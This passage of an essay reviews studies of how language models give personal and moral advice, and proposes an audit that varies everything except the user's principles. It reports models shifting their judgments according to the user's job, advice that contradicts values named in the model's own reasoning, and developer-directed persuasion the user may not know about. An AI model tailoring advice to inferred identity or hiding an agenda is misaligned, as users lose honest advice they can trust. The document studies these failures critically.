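The models rated killing near the top of the scale whatever the user's job, but their ratings of other acts varied much more. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36 points between the professions with the harshest and most lenient ratings, and its rating for depriving someone of pleasure differed by 37. Gemini's widest gap was 22 points, for breaking the law. The differences often reflected the user's job. The models tended to rate lawbreaking more harshly for debt collectors and repossession agents than for community organisers, and GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly for the manager of a casino's gaming floor.

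The users had given the models nothing to agree with, so this isn't ordinary flattery. The models may have guessed the users' moral outlook from their jobs. They may also have assumed the act was done at work, which would be more reasonable, since it is arguably worse for a judge to break the law than for a shopkeeper to. But if a debt collector and a community organiser both believe that people should obey even silly laws, a supportive system should give them the same advice about a silly parking rule.

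The conversations didn't state the user's principles, so the experiment can't show whether a clear statement would have overridden the effect of the user's job. The experiment also lacked a comparison group of users with no job, because the models assumed one even after a generic conversation. Both models are small and older, and they answered without reasoning first. Fourie and colleagues don't claim the result holds for language models in general.

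### The advice models give by default

Value substitution is harder to measure, because researchers need to know the model's own outlook. One way to find out is to compare its advice with that of a community whose outlook is clear. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four models 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, without further instructions, and compared each model's advice with the most popular substantial comment on the post. The study used word lists to measure features such as how far the advice leaned towards leaving the relationship.

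| | Reddit | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards leaving, all posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leaning towards leaving, 153 posts where most commenters favoured it | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Therapy terms per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

In one post, a woman said her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1 nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have detected the same problems but responded more mildly.

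Van Nuenen selected the 153 posts because their comments favoured leaving, which explains part of the gap. A better comparison uses 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm. On those posts the commenters scored 0.64 and the models 0.39, so the models' caution doesn't come only from doubt about whether anything is wrong.

Reddit isn't the right standard either, as van Nuenen stresses. Its voters reward blunt comments, and telling a stranger to leave assumes that she has money and somewhere to go. The models might better serve a woman who believes that marriage is for life, while the commenters might better serve one who believes that nobody should put up with a controlling partner. The study shows that the models favour talking things through by default. But it didn't ask them to apply either belief, so it doesn't show that they would impose their outlook on a user who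 had stated a different one. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a forum member would, the gap between them and the commenters in recommending exit shrank by 38%. However, the models offered even more sympathy in place of permission to act, which suggests that a short instruction only partly shifts the default.

Martin probably can't avoid a model's defaults by switching to another company's model. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Each action expressed a different value from a standard psychological list of ten, such as security, achievement or tradition. They put the questions to ten models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation between any two models' patterns of choice was at least 0.99, where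 1 is a perfect match. Among 47 American participants, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 several times, so chance affected the people's patterns much more. Models had also written the actions, and if the ones for "power" sounded unpleasant, every model would have avoided them. Still, the models' average pattern correlated at 0.99 with the participants' average. A model that by default shares the priorities of an average American will often suit that person well. It is most likely to serve people poorly when their principles are unusual, and these people have the most to gain from a system that uses their own principles.

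### Whether a model can hold an assigned value

A model's default values do no harm if it drops them when a user supplies different ones. Huang and colleagues tested whether models do this, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They first asked each model to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They then told the models to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell, most for Gemini, which lost 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 when the value was achievement.

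Huang and colleagues describe this as resistance to playing a role. For a supportive system, it matters more that the drop was small. Even in the role, the four models together must have picked the matching action at least about 85% of the time. However, each question assigned a single value and offered four ready-made actions, one of them written to express that value. Martin has several principles, and he needs the model to write the advice itself.

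Written advice seems to depart further from a model's professed values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, a model stated which of the same ten values good advice should encourage, discourage or leave alone. It then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values the advice supported. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers get about 0.3, GPT-4o scored 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on a sample of the situations.

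Reasoning before giving advice lowered the score for three of the four models and slightly raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it was more likely to keep security. An ambitious user could therefore see her ambition given weight in the reasoning but ignored in the advice.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Good advice about lending money to a cousin needn't touch on all ten values, and the judging model agreed only moderately well with human annotators. The model giving the advice also chose the values for each case, so the experiment tested whether its advice matched its own choices, not whether it would follow a user's principles. Rakshit and colleagues also tried a remedy that can be applied to principles supplied by a user. They had a set of programs compare the values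 in a text with a target list and rewrite the text where the two differed. Rewriting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it. A supportive system could likewise check a reply against Martin's rule and rewrite it where needed before he saw it.

### Influence the user can't remove

O'Neill and colleagues argue that no technique of this kind will make a system entirely the user's own. Unless users build the whole system themselves, other people decide how it works, and those decisions reflect their values, their commercial interests and the standards of their industry. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when a company nudges users towards a cause it wants to promote. But even a designer with no agenda must choose the order in which options appear, which affects what people choose, and the system has to leave some options out. They borrow a phrase from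 the philosopher John Danaher to say that such a tool might "imprison us within a certain zone of agency".

Over time, using a system may also change what its user cares about without anyone intending it, or keep her values from developing as they would have if she had thought things through alone.

O'Neill and colleagues also claim that a user could probably never confirm that the system serves her values. She reads the advice and can reject it or stop using the system whenever she likes, but she can't reconstruct the many design decisions behind a recommendation, and the software is too complex to inspect. They think the system will likely promote other people's values in places she can't identify. If her own values were sound, using it may then make her morally worse.

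The claim that outside influence can't be removed is convincing, and the nearly identical choices of ten models from different companies show how widely it can extend. The claim that users can't check for it is too strong for current models. Martin can't inspect a model's workings, but he can ask it the same question fifty times with one detail changed, as Fourie and colleagues did. This would reveal some kinds of influence but miss others, such as influence that keeps an option out of every reply.

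### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also tell users which values they have tried to build into their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its "chain of command" ranks fixed rules first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of developers who build apps on the models, then those of users. Defaults apply when nobody has asked for anything different. OpenAI has since revised the document. The August changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, rather than contested moral questions.

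Much of the document calls for a supportive assistant. In one example, someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without first having to justify the business ethically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI's view of what is good for society determined which instructions its models obeyed, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

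On contested questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should by default describe laws, norms and different views without taking a stance. When a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, the recommended reply is that only she can decide, followed by a question about when her feelings began to change. This is closer to a questioning system, and it might frustrate Martin, who already has a rule and wants to know what it requires. But users can override many of the defaults, so he could tell the model to apply his rule and disregard his mood.

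But the chain of command makes it hard for Martin to bind himself. When two instructions of equal authority conflict, the model should follow the later one. If Martin tells it in January to hold him to his rule, and in June to stop mentioning the rule and approve his flight, it should follow the June instruction. Ulysses's crew instead obeyed his earlier order. A company could build an app that stores Martin's January principles among the developer's instructions, which outrank anything he types later, but he would then need the company's cooperation to change them.

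The document also forbids sycophancy. A model shouldn't change its stance just to agree with the user, and it should act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for criticism. Users can explicitly override this rule too.

The assistant argues for a position when a user or developer asks it to. A user who writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind should get a case for taxes. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks what it believes gets an argument against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The document forbids the model to steer users towards any agenda of its own, but this agenda is the developer's. OpenAI limits such customisation more strictly in ChatGPT, so people who use other companies' apps have less protection against hidden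 persuasion.

On a few moral questions the model should take a side without being told to, and say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Under the fixed rules, it should also refuse to help with violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance, whatever the user's principles. A model that followed these rules would presumably refuse to help Huck return Jim. But the rules wouldn't clearly stop it from helping a father write the letter disowning his son for marrying outside the faith.

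Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts, each with a note on what would count as following the rules. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts ranged from writing haiku to handling dangerous requests, so the totals don't show how well the models handle moral advice. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests and didn't try to trick the models.

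### Changing everything except the principles

An auditor could use a similar method to test whether a model's advice depends on the user's principles. She would write a few principles for an imaginary user and choose cases in which they clearly favour one option. Several people should agree on the answers beforehand. Otherwise the model might fail only because it interpreted a principle differently, and working out what a principle requires was the harder step for models in the AMAeval benchmark.

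Next she would vary details that shouldn't matter. Martin might long to fly or love trains, he might be a debt collector or a community organiser, and he might mention that all his colleagues fly. She would have to avoid details that change the case, such as making him a surgeon on call that night, which would give him a new reason to hurry home.

She would also need versions with a different principle. Without them, an assistant that recommended the train to everyone would pass. Suppose that in half the versions Martin's rule is to spend every night at home with his children if he can, which favours the flight. The auditor could then calculate two numbers from the share of replies that recommend the train:

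effect of principles = average share under the no-flying rule − average share under the home-at-night rule

effect of wishes = average share when he wants the train − average share when he wants to fly

These are imaginary results for four assistants:

| Assistant | No flying, wants train | No flying, wants to fly | Home at night, wants train | Home at night, wants to fly | Effect of principles | Effect of wishes |
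|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows his principles | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Follows his wishes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Always puts family evenings first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows both to some extent | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 50 | 30 |

The third assistant gives the right advice in half the versions, but only because its own value happens to match Martin's. The auditor could make the same calculation for Martin's job or his colleagues' habits. She should use many cases besides travel, because a model might follow a rule about trains but not one about lending money. If its mistakes keep favouring the same value, that value probably comes from the model or its developer.

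A model's answers vary, so each version needs many runs in fresh conversations, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. A share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 replies, and about 30 with ten. The graders should judge the final advice, since the reasoning may mention a principle that the advice doesn't follow. They should see Martin's principles but not his wishes or his job, which might influence them too. Companies update their models often, so a good result would need regular retesting.

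Martin could run a rough version of this test himself. Before acting on advice that suits him, he could open a new conversation, state the same principles and facts, and claim to want the opposite. If the advice changes, he has good reason to distrust it.

Neither version of the test would reveal an option that the model never mentions. Comparing several models might not help, because their choices were so similar in Huang and colleagues' study. The auditor could instead ask people who live by the same rule what they would do. Someone who gave up flying years ago might ask Martin why he can't hold the meeting by video.
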